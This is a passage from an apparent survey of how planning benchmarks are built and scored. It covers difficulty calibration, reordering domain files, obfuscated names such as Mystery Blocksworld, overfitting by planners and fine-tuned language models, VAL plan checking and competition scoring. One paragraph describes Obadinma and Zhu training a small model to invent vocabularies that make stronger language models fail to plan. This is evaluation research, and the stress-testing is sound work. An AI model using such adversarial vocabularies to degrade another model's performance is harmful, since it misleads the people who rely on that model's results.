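All seven models did worse at level 4 than at level 1, but six of them did better at level 4 than at level 3. Much of this is probably because most types of problem were too easy or too hard for a change in difficulty to show clearly. GPT-5.6 Sol found the best decision in at least 94% of attempts in three types and under 7% in six others, which left only one type in between. Its score fell more, from 87.8 to 61.7, when good but imperfect decisions received partial credit.

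The operation count also measures the work of an algorithm that the models need not follow. Four models solved every instance of Basket Assembly, whose exact algorithm can take exponential time, while no model exceeded 2% on Transit Routing, whose algorithm is polynomial. However, Xu and colleagues fixed the instances before testing any model, so their selection cannot favour a particular model.

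Someone building a Blocksworld test for language models could combine these methods, but researchers have tried only some of the steps.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Fix the generator's settings, then draw new problems | Tried by Choi and colleagues |
| Adjust the settings to reach chosen success rates | Tried by Choi and colleagues with one reference model |
| Judge each level by the best of several models | Inferred from Autoscale |
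| Put most levels where success falls from about 90% to 10% | Inferred from the information formula |
| Add a few levels that a weak model solves and a few that no model solves | Inferred from Autoscale |

### Recalibrating as models improve

Even a well-spaced test eventually becomes too easy. On Autoscale's agile instances, the best planner from the 2014 group solved all 30 in four of the 26 domains, and the best from 2018 did so in nine. Torralba and colleagues have since released a set calibrated on the 2018 planners and recommend rerunning Autoscale as planners improve.

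METR's tests became outdated much faster. According to Understanding AI, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% point between 5 and 66 hours. The range was very wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure. Their update added tasks that take people far longer than earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

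Adding harder problems takes much less work for a generated puzzle, because nobody has to design each task or time people on it. But changing the levels changes what a score means, so Choi and colleagues freeze the settings within each version of NOLLI and treat any recalibration as a new version. A tester who wants to follow progress across versions could keep some of the old levels in the new test and run a few models on both versions, so that the two success curves overlap.

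## Names and wording in the problem description

A tester who has chosen the domain, the instances and their difficulty can still write the same problem in many ways. Reordering the lines in a domain file or renaming its actions doesn't change which plans are valid, but reordering can change planners' scores and renaming can change language models' scores.

### Reordering a domain file

Howe and Dahlman had shown that reordering can change a planner's results, but they tried only ten orders per problem. In *On the Effective Configuration of Planning Domain Models*, Vallati, Hutter and colleagues (2015) searched for the best order of the kinds of fact, the actions, and the preconditions and effects within each action. Parking, the simplest of their seven domains, has only five kinds of fact and four actions, but it can be written as about 500 trillion equivalent files.

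Vallati and colleagues' search program gave each line a number between 0 and 1 and sorted the lines by number. It then ran a planner on training instances, learned which numbers tended to go with short solving times, and tried promising new ones for up to five days. They did this for six planners, using about 3,800 random instances in total, and kept roughly 50 instances per domain for the final comparison, with a time limit of 300 seconds.

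| Planner and domain | Solved with the original file | Solved with the reordered file |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, Tetris | 17% | 52% |
| LPG, Tetris | 9% | 37% |
| LPG, Matching-Bw | 58% | 78% |
| Mercury, Rovers | 53% | 67% |
| Yahsp3, Depots | 88% | 100% |

These are the five largest gains among the 42 combinations of planner and domain. In the other 37, the share of solved instances changed by six percentage points or less, and in a few it fell.

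The main cause is probably how planners break ties. Several states often look equally close to the goal, and many planners then pick the one they generated first, which depends on the order of the actions in the file. In Depots, a domain about moving crates, Yahsp3 was fastest when the action for loading crates came early in the file and the action for dropping them came late, roughly the order in which a plan uses them.

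To see how this would affect a competition, Vallati and colleagues scored the six planners under the 2014 agile contest rules, once with the original files and once with a single reordered file per domain, used for every planner.

| Place | Original files | Reordered files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yahsp3 (297) | Yahsp3 (306) |
| 2 | LPG (168) | LPG (189) |
| 3 | Madagascar (121) | Probe (173) |
| 4 | Probe (112) | Jasper (123) |
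| 5 | Mercury (91) | Madagascar (119) |
| 6 | Jasper (90) | Mercury (105) |

The top two stayed the same, but all the other planners changed places. A random reordering would probably change the ranking less, because these orders came from a search for large improvements. Still, the order of lines in a competition file is mostly arbitrary, so a gap as small as the one between Mercury and Jasper means little.

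### From Mystery to Mystery Blocksworld

Names make no difference to an ordinary planner, which treats them as labels. Researchers can build the same property into a planner that learns. *GADAR* (2026) describes one that turns each task into a graph, and an automatic test renames everything in a task and confirms that the graph stays identical. Names can affect a language model, because it was trained on a lot of text in which words like "stack" and "holding" occur together.

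Obfuscation replaces meaningful names with arbitrary ones while leaving the structure alone. It goes back to the first competition in 1998, where Drew McDermott included a domain called Mystery, whose objects and actions had uninformative names. Howe and Dahlman explain in *AIPS Competitions*, a section of their 2002 article, that the contest's two mystery domains were disguised logistics problems. The planners ignored names, so the disguise could only hide the problem from people. That mattered because, according to ICAPS, entrants had two or three days to tune their planners during the first round.

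Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues borrowed the idea for language models in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). They disguised Blocksworld, on which they had already tested the models, so that they could compare the two scores. One version, which they called deceptive, uses real words with unrelated meanings. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists the substitutions:

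| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| pick up, put down | attack, succumb |
| stack, unstack | overcome, feast |
| on the table, clear | planet, province |
| hand empty, holding | harmony, pain |
| on top of | craves |

The action for unstacking a block then looks like this:

```
(:action feast
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (craves ?x ?y) (province ?x) (harmony))
  :effect (and (pain ?x) (province ?y)
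               (not (craves ?x ?y)) (not (province ?x))
               (not (harmony))))
```

The six-step plan for the three-block problem becomes "feast c from a, succumb c, attack b, overcome b from c, attack a, overcome a from b." It is the same plan, and a planner finds it just as easily.

The language models of early 2023 solved almost none of the problems in this form. GPT-3 solved none of 600 and Instruct-GPT3 solved seven. With randomised names, GPT-3 solved one and Instruct-GPT3 solved five. Valmeekam and colleagues took the drop from ordinary Blocksworld as a sign that the models might be relying on the meanings of the words.

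A model can also score zero simply because it doesn't use the new names. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, a model produced no valid plans for the disguised problems because it ignored the new names and wrote ordinary Blocksworld actions. Those actions could often be carried out in sequence in the original domain, but a checker that accepts only the new names marks such an answer wrong even if the plan is good.

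Many tests also translate the problem into English. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* does this with a template that follows the PDDL almost word for word. Freer translations can change the problem. For example, Katz and colleagues found that an early version of one benchmark translated `get-pop`, the action of fetching a soda in the Movie domain, as "get population of an object".

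### Renaming a little at a time

Debnath and colleagues measured the effect of names by replacing them gradually. They tested Qwen 2.5-72B on 40 Blocksworld instances with known shortest plans, first with the original names and then with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the names of facts and actions replaced by meaningless ones. The shortest plans stayed the same throughout.

| Names replaced | Valid plans | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
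|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 of 40 | 67.5% | 52.0–79.9% |
| 25% | 25 of 40 | 62.5% | 47.0–75.8% |
| 50% | 19 of 40 | 47.5% | 32.9–62.5% |
| 75% | 15 of 40 | 37.5% | 24.2–53.0% |
| 100% | 16 of 40 | 40.0% | 26.3–55.4% |

The model never used the prompt's option to answer that no plan existed, so all the extra failures were malformed plans or plans with illegal actions. With 40 instances, the overall drop is reliable but the differences between neighbouring levels are not. Blocksworld has nine names for facts and actions, so each level replaced about two more, and the effect of a level may depend on which two.

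Using the same instances at every level turned out to be important. In a separate comparison, Debnath and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5-72B independently generated sets of ordinary and fully renamed Blocksworld instances. It solved 30% of the ordinary ones and 35% of the renamed ones, which alone might suggest that renaming helps slightly. But the model's score differed more between the two samples of ordinary instances (67.5% and 30%) than between the original and new names.

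Corrêa and colleagues found that when random strings replaced the names in the problem description, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6% fewer tasks and DeepSeek R1 about 41% fewer.

### Different kinds of meaningless names

The size of the drop also depends on what replaces the original names. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) tested four models on 35 games whose rules were written in a formal language similar in spirit to PDDL. Each model received the rules and five moves and had to write out the resulting state. The table shows how often each model got the state exactly right.

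| Model | Original names | Random strings | Placeholders (term1, term2, …) | Unrelated dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 64% | 58% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 41% | 43% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39% | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 6% | 1% | 0% |

Every model did worst with dictionary words. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that the words' everyday meanings conflict with the rules, while placeholders look so alike that a model may mix them up.

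The models did not have to plan in this test, because they were given the moves. New names therefore make it harder to keep track of a state, even when there is nothing to search for. The handicap also grew with the number of moves. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between the original names and placeholders was 9 percentage points after one move and 18 after ten. Success can therefore fall faster with problem size on an obfuscated test than on the original, even though both contain the same problems.

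Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent vocabularies for planning problems, rewarding it when a stronger model failed to plan with them. They used a solver to confirm that every renamed problem still had a solution. On Blocksworld problems in English, DeepSeek R1's success rate was 89% with the original names, 56% with random English words and 33% with the small model's vocabularies. On an easier task, in which an agent fetches a key and unlocks a door, the rates were 83%, 73% and 14%.

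These vocabularies were designed to cause failures, so they show how large the effect can get, not its usual size. Vallati and colleagues ran a comparable search for the worst line orders in Depots and Tetris, and those orders lowered the share of instances the planners solved by only about two percentage points compared with the original files.

Obadinma and Zhu also asked DeepSeek R1 to guess the ordinary meaning of each invented name. It guessed most of them correctly, and it solved a large share of the problems when the researchers rewrote them with its guesses. However, it often failed when it had to decode the names and plan at the same time.

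*Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) found that when language models wrote planning programs instead of plans, the programs did better in several settings after meaningful names were removed from the problem description. The reasons remain unclear.

### The dispute over obfuscated tests

Obfuscation is meant to separate a problem's structure from its familiar words. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* compares Mystery Blocksworld to the wug test, in which children show that they know how plurals work by forming the plural of a made-up word. A model that has only memorised sentences about stacking blocks should fail when the words for blocks and stacking are replaced.

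Katz and colleagues disagree. They accept that public problems may be in the training data, but argue that uninformative or misleading names "may introduce ambiguity for language models" and lower their scores for reasons unrelated to planning. They would rather generate new random instances with the original names.

The evidence supports part of each position. The results on games and on invented vocabularies show that names can make problems harder for reasons that have little to do with search, as Katz and colleagues suspected. But although new instances protect against memorised instances, a model can still use a memorised method, such as the two-stage one for Blocksworld. Obfuscation makes that knowledge harder to use, but not impossible, since Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised some disguised domains from their structure alone.

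Whether the handicap from obfuscated names matters depends on the claim being tested. A model meant to replace a planner has to handle any valid PDDL file, including one with unhelpful names, so the score with obfuscated names is a fair test. If the claim is that a model can plan deliveries for a company whose files use the words "truck" and "package", the score with the original names is more relevant.

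| Comparison | What a difference can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| One model, same instances, original names and random strings | How much the model depends on names | Whether it had memorised the solutions |
| One model, same instances, random strings and misleading words | The cost of misleading meanings | Whether it can plan |
| One model, published and new instances of equal difficulty, original names | Whether it had memorised the instances | Whether it had memorised a method for the domain |
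| Two models, same obfuscated instances | Which is better at decoding and planning together | Which is better at planning alone |

A success is also more informative than a failure. Familiar words cannot explain how a model solves a large problem full of random strings, but a failure could come from weak planning, trouble with the names or use of the old names in the answer.

A tester could partly separate the effect of memory from the difficulty of decoding unfamiliar names by applying the same renaming to a famous domain and a newly invented one. No model can have memorised a method for the new domain, so any drop in performance there reflects the names. A much larger drop on the famous domain would suggest that the model had also relied on what it knew about that domain. This estimate would be rough because domains may differ in how much their names help, and a convincing test would need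 several domains of each kind.

### Several namings of each instance

One set of new names is not enough, because some vocabularies are harder than others. These differences add to the error in an average, just as differences between domains do. If the success rate has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across vocabularies, a test with a single vocabulary has a standard error of at least 15 points, however many instances it contains. With 50 vocabularies, that part of the error falls to about 2 points. Obadinma and Zhu used 250 instances, with five for each vocabulary, which gives about 50 vocabularies.

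The best design combines this with the paired instances of Debnath and colleagues:

1. Generate the instances and keep a version of each with the original names.
2. Make several more versions of each instance, each with its own set of random strings. Shuffle the order of the lines in every version, including the one with the original names.
3. Run the original version as many times as there are renamed versions. Otherwise, ordinary variation between attempts would look like an effect of the names.
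4. Translate each plan back into the original names before checking it, and count separately any answers that used the old names.
5. Report how many versions of each instance the model solved, along with the average for each kind of name.

With 40 instances and five renamed versions of each, this takes 400 answers from each model instead of 40. It shows whether a model solves the same instances each time the names change, or different ones.

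## Overfitting to known domains

Changing the names in Blocksworld doesn't change the underlying problem, so a solver may do well on the renamed version mainly because its developers have worked with that domain for years. A solver overfits to a benchmark when this familiarity raises its score there without making it better at other problems. This can happen without cheating, because developers keep the changes that raise the score on the public problems, and after enough rounds the program is tuned to those problems.

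### Hidden domain knowledge in SGPlan

SGPlan was a planner that split a problem into smaller ones and solved them separately. It won the International Planning Competition's contests for problems whose actions take time in 2004 and 2006, and the next version, SGPlan 6, won again in 2008. The organisers described SGPlan 6 as a general method. When Lequen and colleagues collected old planners for their *Planner Museum*, they inspected its source code and confirmed that it relied on domain-specific knowledge. They called this unfair competition and left out the whole SGPlan family.

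Lequen and colleagues give no details of this knowledge. In general, a program could look for a telltale combination of actions in the domain file and then switch to rules its developers wrote for that domain. Such rules are useless in a domain the developers have never seen, and SGPlan 6 was not impressive on the secret domains of 2008. It scored 125.63 in the contest it won, while the organisers' unranked baseline scored 144.04 by ignoring time and then scheduling the resulting plan. In the main satisficing contest, SGPlan 6 scored 139.64 and the baseline 175.73. A weak general method could have produced the same scores, so on their own they are not evidence of hidden rules.

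A planner can fairly use domain knowledge if everyone knows that it does. According to Hoffmann and Edelkamp (2005), the 2000 competition admitted both fully automatic planners and hand-tailored ones, which could use additional knowledge about a domain. A planner with built-in rules for Blocksworld could have legitimately entered as a hand-tailored planner.

### Planners tuned on past domains

Automatic tuning explicitly fits a planner to old domains. In *Learning Portfolios of Automatically Tuned Planners*, Seipp, Braun and colleagues (2012) started with Fast Downward, a planning system with about 30 trillion possible combinations of settings. For each of 21 domains from the 1998 to 2006 competitions, a program searched for the settings that solved that domain's problems fastest.

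The results were partly specific to the domain. The settings tuned on Trucks, a delivery domain, solved 23 of its 30 problems, more than any other set of settings. But they solved only 8 of 30 in TPP, a domain about buying goods at different markets, where nine of the 21 sets solved all 30.

Seipp and colleagues then combined the 21 tuned planners into portfolios, which run several planners one after another within the same half hour. This works because a planner usually solves a problem quickly or not at all. They tried seven methods of dividing the time, some with variants, which made ten portfolios in total. To discourage overfitting, they ignored each planner's results on the domain they had tuned it on. They tested the portfolios on the 14 domains of the 2011 competition, which they had not used for tuning. The table shows six of the ten portfolios.

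| Way of dividing the 30 minutes | Training score (of 21) | Score on the 2011 domains (of 280) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search for the best division | 19.49 | 230.28 |
| Adding time step by step where it helps most | 19.39 | 228.82 |
| Equal shares for the best subset of planners | 19.28 | 229.14 |
| Equal shares for all 21 planners | 19.22 | 236.84 |
| Equal shares for one planner from each of 16 groups | 19.18 | 235.17 |
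| Raising the time limit in steps of 10 seconds | 18.73 | 231.10 |

All ten portfolios beat LAMA, the competition's winner, which scored 205.59. The best portfolio gave each planner 85 seconds. Four others scored higher than it in training but lower on the new domains. In their slides, Seipp and colleagues called the random search prone to overfitting. The gaps between portfolios are small, at most 8 points out of 280, so their exact order means little. But the training scores did not help in picking the best portfolio, and their rank correlation with the test scores was about −0.2 across all ten.

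Fast Downward Stone Soup is an earlier portfolio whose developers chose the planners by hand and set the time shares according to results on past competitions. Its two versions scored 184.12 and 174.45 in the same experiment. The better one lost to LAMA by 21 points because of two domains, Barman and Visitall, in which it scored 10.29 points and LAMA 33.17. It was slightly ahead in the other 12 domains. A portfolio fitted to old domains can therefore look as good as its rivals until the test includes a domain that none of its planners can handle.

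### Learning tracks

Several competitions since 2008 have had a learning track, in which planners are meant to train on the test's domains. In *Automatic Generation of Efficient Domain-Optimized Planners from Generic Parametrized Planners*, Vallati, Fawcett and colleagues describe how they prepared a planner for it. They took LPG, which starts from a flawed plan and repairs it step by step, and exposed 62 adjustable settings. They tuned these on 2,000 fairly small instances in each of nine domains, and separately on a mixture of all nine, then tested the results on larger instances. This table shows the average solving time in seconds on the largest ones, counting only those that all three versions solved.

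| Domain | Default settings | Tuned on all nine domains | Tuned on this domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 320.9 | 144.8 | 30.8 |
| N-Puzzle (sliding tiles) | 343.7 | 157.6 | 4.4 |
| Zenotravel | 293.9 | 42.9 | 2.9 |
| Rovers | 247.8 | 48.3 | 52.7 |

Tuning on a single domain made LPG up to about 100 times faster, and the gains held on instances much larger than those used for training. Tuning on a mixture of domains usually helped less. LPG's developers had spent years adjusting the default settings. On a sample of medium-sized instances, LPG solved 84% with the default settings and 32% with random ones.

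The 2008 and 2011 learning contests also compared each planner with and without what it had learned. In 2011, learning added 128.3 points to the speed score of the winner, PbP2, but lowered another entrant's score by 18 points. In 2008, the planner PbP solved 96% of the problems, the most of any entrant, but learning slightly lowered its speed score. Its high score came mostly from the planners it had started with. A single score after training would not have shown this. Testers can make the same comparison for a language model if they have access to it both before and after training.

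### How competitions limit overfitting

The competition's main protections work against different problems, and each leaves a gap.

| Protection | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen domains | Writing rules for the test's domains | New domains may resemble old ones, and each is new only once |
| Published source code | Keeping special rules secret for good | Somebody has to read the code |
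| Organisers run the planners | Adjusting a planner between rounds | Tuning on old domains before submission |
| Separate tracks | Ranking trained planners against untrained ones | An entrant may not disclose its domain knowledge |

SGPlan is an example of the gap in the second row. Teams had to publish their code in 2008, but the *Planner Museum* appeared 18 years later. Before 2008, teams did not have to publish anything, and Lequen and colleagues left out some early planners because they could not get the code.

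Most of these protections are unavailable to someone testing a commercial language model. The company usually runs the model on its own computers and does not release its training data, so a tester cannot check what the model was trained on. Unseen domains are the main protection left, and even they are less secure once the tester has sent them to the company's servers.

### Was the progress in planning real?

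The *Planner Museum* found steady progress, but some of it may have come from fitting planners to the test domains, since the developers of the 2023 planners could have practised on all of them.

Its results allow a stricter comparison. Since 2008, teams have entered without seeing the domains, so neither the planners in a competition nor older ones can have been fitted to that year's new domains. The table gives the number of instances solved in each year's new domains.

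| Domains introduced in | Best planner from that year's competition | Best older planner |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | C3, 121 | Fast Forward (2000), 119 |
| 2011 | LAMA, 122 | LAMA, 2008 version, 101 |
| 2014 | Mercury, 64 | Fast Downward Stone Soup (2011), 86 |
| 2018 | Saarplan, 108 | Mercury (2014), 99 |

The new planners were ahead in three of the four years, but in 2014 an older planner won easily. The comparison slightly favours the older group because it has more planners to pick the best from. Progress is clearer over a longer period. On the 2018 domains, Fast Forward (2000) solved 53 instances, LAMA (2008) solved 79, LAMA (2011) solved 90 and Saarplan solved 108. Their developers had not seen these domains, so the improvement was real, although less regular than the overall totals suggest.

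As in Scanalyzer, an old planner still leads in Satellite, where SimPlanner (2002) solves about twice as many instances as recent planners.

LAMA's strong results in the 2023 competition seem to conflict with the museum's totals, where newer planners such as Levitron are well ahead of it. Fitting to old domains may explain part of this difference, but so may the scoring, since the museum counts solved instances and the agile contest rewards speed. DecStar, the agile winner, gave up some coverage for speed.

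### What a language model may have memorised

A language model can overfit without anyone tuning it for a test, because planning problems and their solutions are on the internet. Katz and colleagues note that researchers took the widely used Game of 24 and mini-crossword test sets from public puzzle websites. They also cite a contamination study in which Hu and colleagues found that the leading models had memorised PDDL.

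A model may have memorised the plan for a published problem, the text of a domain file, or a method that works for the whole domain. Newly generated instances protect only against memorised plans.

A model can learn a method that solves every instance a domain's generator can produce, and it will then pass any number of new instances without searching for a plan. In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025), language models wrote a Python program for each domain that solves its tasks directly. In 12 domains, GPT-4o wrote at least one program that solved every test task. The researchers checked these programs by hand and concluded that they would solve any task from the domain's generator.

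### Language models trained to plan

What a model learns from fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen set of examples, can be narrow. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 4,000 problems from each of eight domains, all with plans of 3 to 16 actions, then tested it on four kinds of new problems.

| Test problems | Valid plans | Plans with only legal actions |
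|---|---|---|
| Same domains, same plan lengths | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Same domains, 17 to 32 actions | 34.8% | 42.3% |
| Tower of Hanoi and Storage, which were not in training | 0% | 20.1% |
| Blocksworld and Logistics with disguised names | 0% | 0% |

A test with only the first kind of problem would have suggested that the model had mastered planning. PlanGPT's developers had tested it in roughly this way, on problems generated with the same settings as its training data.

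Huang and colleagues tried several remedies. Shuffling the order of the lines in the training problems raised the share of legal plans in the two new domains from 20.1% to 75.5%, but none of those plans reached the goal. Only reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it the right ones, helped substantially. A valid plan earned full marks, and an invalid one earned partial credit for overlapping with a known solution. This raised the share of valid plans to 41.5% on the longer problems and 12.5% in the new domains.

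Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, found much the same with a smaller model trained on 40,000 problems from ten domains. It solved 82.9% of new problems in those domains but none of 500 problems in two others, Rovers and Briefcase. Its plans for the new domains rarely broke the rules, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. Rewarding the model for plans that passed an automatic check did not help it in new domains. Even the 82.9% may be too high, because the check for duplicate problems does not catch renamed copies, so some test problems may also have appeared in the training set under different names.

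These were small models with few training domains, and Belcamino and colleagues note that broader training might produce more general skills. What a model learns also matters. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes a model trained to choose which of 21 specialised agents should act next on a planning problem. Its success rates on four domains left out of training were within about 5 to 8 percentage points of those on the seven it trained on. Choosing which agent should repair a faulty plan may carry over to new domains more easily than writing the plan.

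### Puzzle generators as training data

Reinforcement learning needs many problems whose answers a program can check, and puzzle generators provide them. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) offer more than 100 generators with matching checkers, for tasks such as algebra, graph problems and games. They argue that generating problems removes the worry about memorisation, because no two instances are identical.

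However, different instances can have the same answer. One of the generators makes 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles with 8 to 12 empty squares. It can produce millions of different puzzles, but only 288 completed grids exist. A model that had memorised those grids could solve every puzzle by finding the one that matches the filled squares.

Generators can also be the source of both the test and the training data:

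- *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) uses Enigmata, a collection of puzzle generators. Its researchers made 161,213 training problems with the official script and tested on 998 others, all from 35 types of puzzle. According to *SAT-RL* (2026), the Enigmata test set includes the Game of 24 and four sliding-tile puzzles.
- *AutoLogi* (2025) uses one method to produce both a benchmark of logic puzzles and training data.
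- *SynLogic* (2025) has 35 generated tasks. Its researchers set the upper limit of difficulty at the hardest level where DeepSeek R1 or o3-mini solved a problem at least once in ten attempts, which is close to the range a tester would choose for models of that strength.
- *Reasoning Core* extends the idea to training on the generated answers themselves.

Training on one kind of puzzle can improve a model's performance on others, but not always. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on one category of task and tested it on others. After training on algorithmic tasks, its algebra score rose from 24% to 53% and its geometry score from 1% to 23%. Its games score barely changed, going from 8.4% to 9.2% after training on algebra and to 7.6% after training on logic. An improvement on one kind of puzzle is therefore weak evidence of an improvement on another, unless somebody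 has tested both.

### When fresh instances are enough

Whether training on a domain invalidates a test in that domain depends on the claim. If a delivery company wants a model to plan its routes, the model can train on thousands of delivery problems. New instances of the company's own kind of problem are the right test, as they were in the learning tracks. Testing the claim that a model can plan in unfamiliar situations requires domains that were not in its training. Comparing two models also requires domains that neither has trained on if only one of them has practised on the generator, since the comparison would otherwise be like ranking a hand-tailored planner against an automatic one.

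Fresh instances are more informative in some domains than in others. The two-stage method works on any new Blocksworld instance. Sokoban, however, is PSPACE-complete, so no fast method solves every instance unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Practice can still help, as in the experiments by Vallati and colleagues, where tuning raised the share of medium-sized Sokoban instances that LPG solved from 76% to 97%. But a solver that does well on fresh, hard Sokoban instances probably also has to do some search. The instances have to be hard because a simple rule of thumb may be enough to solve easy ones.

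Publishing a generator lets others check a test and extend it, but also gives developers an unlimited supply of practice problems. Keeping the random seeds secret protects only the test's instances. A tester who wants to measure general planning ability would also have to hold back a few whole domains, publish them with the results, and write new ones for the next round. Some recent tests of agents include newly written domains, but these can become training data as soon as they are public.

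## Checking plans and scoring solvers

In planning, a program can determine which of a solver's plans are valid. The tester still has to choose how to combine the results into a score, and some of these choices change which solver wins.

### How VAL checks a plan

Entrants in the third planning competition, in 2002, produced several thousand plans. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes the validator developed to check them. VAL takes a domain file, an instance file and a plan, and replays the plan one action at a time, updating the list of true facts. It rejects the plan if an action is illegal or a goal fact is missing at the end.

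In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) used VAL's reports to train a language model. One of their example reports is for a flawed plan to stack three blocks. Blocks a, b and c start on the table, and the goal is to have a on b and b on c, but the plan leaves out picking up a.

| Step | Action | Facts removed | Facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pick up b | b on table; hand empty; b clear | holding b |
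| 2 | stack b on c | holding b; c clear | hand empty; b on c; b clear |
| 3 | stack a on b | (the action is illegal) | |

VAL prints the message "(stack a b) has an unsatisfied precondition at time 3" with the advice "Set (holding a) to true". The advice comes from the structure of the precondition. If an action needs several facts, VAL lists each missing one, and if any one of several would do, it lists them as alternatives. It does not usually compute which action would supply the missing fact, because in the worst case that is as hard as planning.

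A plan can also fail by ending without reaching the goal or by using an illegal object in an action. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) describes a system that translates all three kinds of error into English and gives them to a language model before its next attempt.

Plans are harder to check when quantities change continuously. Howey and colleagues extended VAL for work on the Mars lander Beagle 2, whose battery charge had to stay above a minimum while the lander drew and generated power. Such a condition can hold at the start and end of an action but fail in between. One of their examples is t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for times between 0 and 3. The left side is 1 at t = 0 and 73 at t = 3, but about −0.44 at t = 0.5. VAL therefore has to find the points where the expression crosses zero.

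Even a planner with a proof of correctness needs its plans checked, because the proof depends on its developers' reading of PDDL, which may differ from other people's, and the program may contain bugs. VAL checks plans against the domain file, so if the file omits the rule that the hand must be empty before it lifts a block, VAL will accept plans that break that rule. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) tests domain files written by a language model. It runs plans known to be valid through VAL with the new file, and if VAL rejects one, the file contains a mistake.

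### Why checking for the cheapest plan is harder

Checking the six-action plan for the three-block problem takes 16 look-ups, 14 for preconditions and two for the goal. The number of look-ups grows roughly in proportion to the plan's length. To confirm that the plan is optimal, a program also has to rule out every better one. As Katz and colleagues point out, this check is PSPACE-complete in general, like planning itself.

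To check optimal planners in 2008, the organisers would try to find the lowest-cost plans themselves, mainly with programs written for each domain, according to the International Planning Competition's *Evaluation schema*. A planner that returned even one suboptimal plan scored zero for the whole domain, although the organisers would try to give its team a chance to fix the bug. Gamer won that year with 115 solved instances, four more than the runner-up. The competition's results list 22 of them in Elevators, so one suboptimal plan there would have cut its score to 93 and put it behind the runner-up.

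The penalty makes sense because an optimal planner is supposed to guarantee that its plans have the lowest possible cost. Organisers may not know that cost for every instance, so they have to trust some of the answers. One suboptimal plan shows that the guarantee is false, which casts doubt on the answers they could not check. *Automated Planning Performance* (Kvarnström, 2019) describes an additional rule that disqualifies a planner with suboptimal plans in several domains. The 2023 learning track of the International Planning Competition applied both penalties to invalid plans.

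A language model does not guarantee that its plans are optimal, and Katz and colleagues consider it meaningless to count how often a solver without that guarantee happens to find an optimal plan. They are right about claims of optimal planning, but a tester making a claim about plan quality can use a score that gives partial credit.

### Coverage, quality and time

The competitions use three main scores. Each gives a planner between 0 and 1 point per instance, and the planner's total is the sum.

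| Score | Points for a solved instance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1 | A valid plan within the time limit earns 1 |
| Quality | C*/C, where C is the plan's cost and C* the best known cost | An eight-action plan earns 6/8 = 0.75 if the best has six actions |
| Time | 1 − log T / log 300, where T is the time in seconds, or 1 if T is below 1 | A plan found in 10 seconds earns 1 − 2.30/5.70 = 0.60 |

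Coverage suits optimal planning because all correct plans for an instance have the same cost. The table gives the time score for agile planning, which has a 300-second limit. Because this score is logarithmic, a planner gains 0.12 points by halving its time, whether from 200 seconds to 100 or from 4 to 2.

In 2023, the organisers used the same instances for the satisficing contest, which rewards plan quality, and the agile contest, which rewards speed. The scores below come from *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023), and the rankings exclude the organisers' baseline.

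| Planner | Quality score | Time score |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu | 71.86 (1st) | 35.93 (5th) |
| Levitron | 71.79 (2nd) | 35.61 (6th) |
| Fast Downward Stone Soup 2023 | 70.88 (3rd) | 37.82 (2nd) |
| DecStar | 62.85 (8th) | 40.25 (1st) |

Teams could enter a different version of their planner in each contest, so the table compares versions as well as scores. The two scores sometimes give the same ranking. They did in the 2023 learning track, so the organisers gave awards only for quality (International Planning Competition, *IPC 2023*, 2023).

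### Scores that depend on the other entrants

The quality score depends on the best known cost, which may come from another entrant's plan. In the ICAPS workshop volume, Jendrik Seipp showed that adding a third planner can therefore reverse the order of the first two. In his example, the organisers' initial reference plans cost 2 for the first task and 6 for the second.

| | Planner A | Planner B | Planner C |
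|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of plan for task 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Cost of plan for task 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Quality score if only A and B enter | 2/5 + 4/4 = 1.4 | 2/4 + 4/5 = 1.3 | |
| Quality score if all three enter | 2/5 + 1/4 = 0.65 | 2/4 + 1/5 = 0.7 | 2/5 + 1/1 = 1.4 |

When plans are scored against the best known plan, solver A can beat solver B until solver C finds a much better plan for the second task. That shrinks A's advantage on that task but leaves B's advantage on the first unchanged. Finding the best possible reference plans in advance, ideally with a solver written for the domain, largely avoids the problem. Scores can still change later. After the 2008 contest, the International Planning Competition published a second set of results with better reference plans, which lowered the planners' scores.

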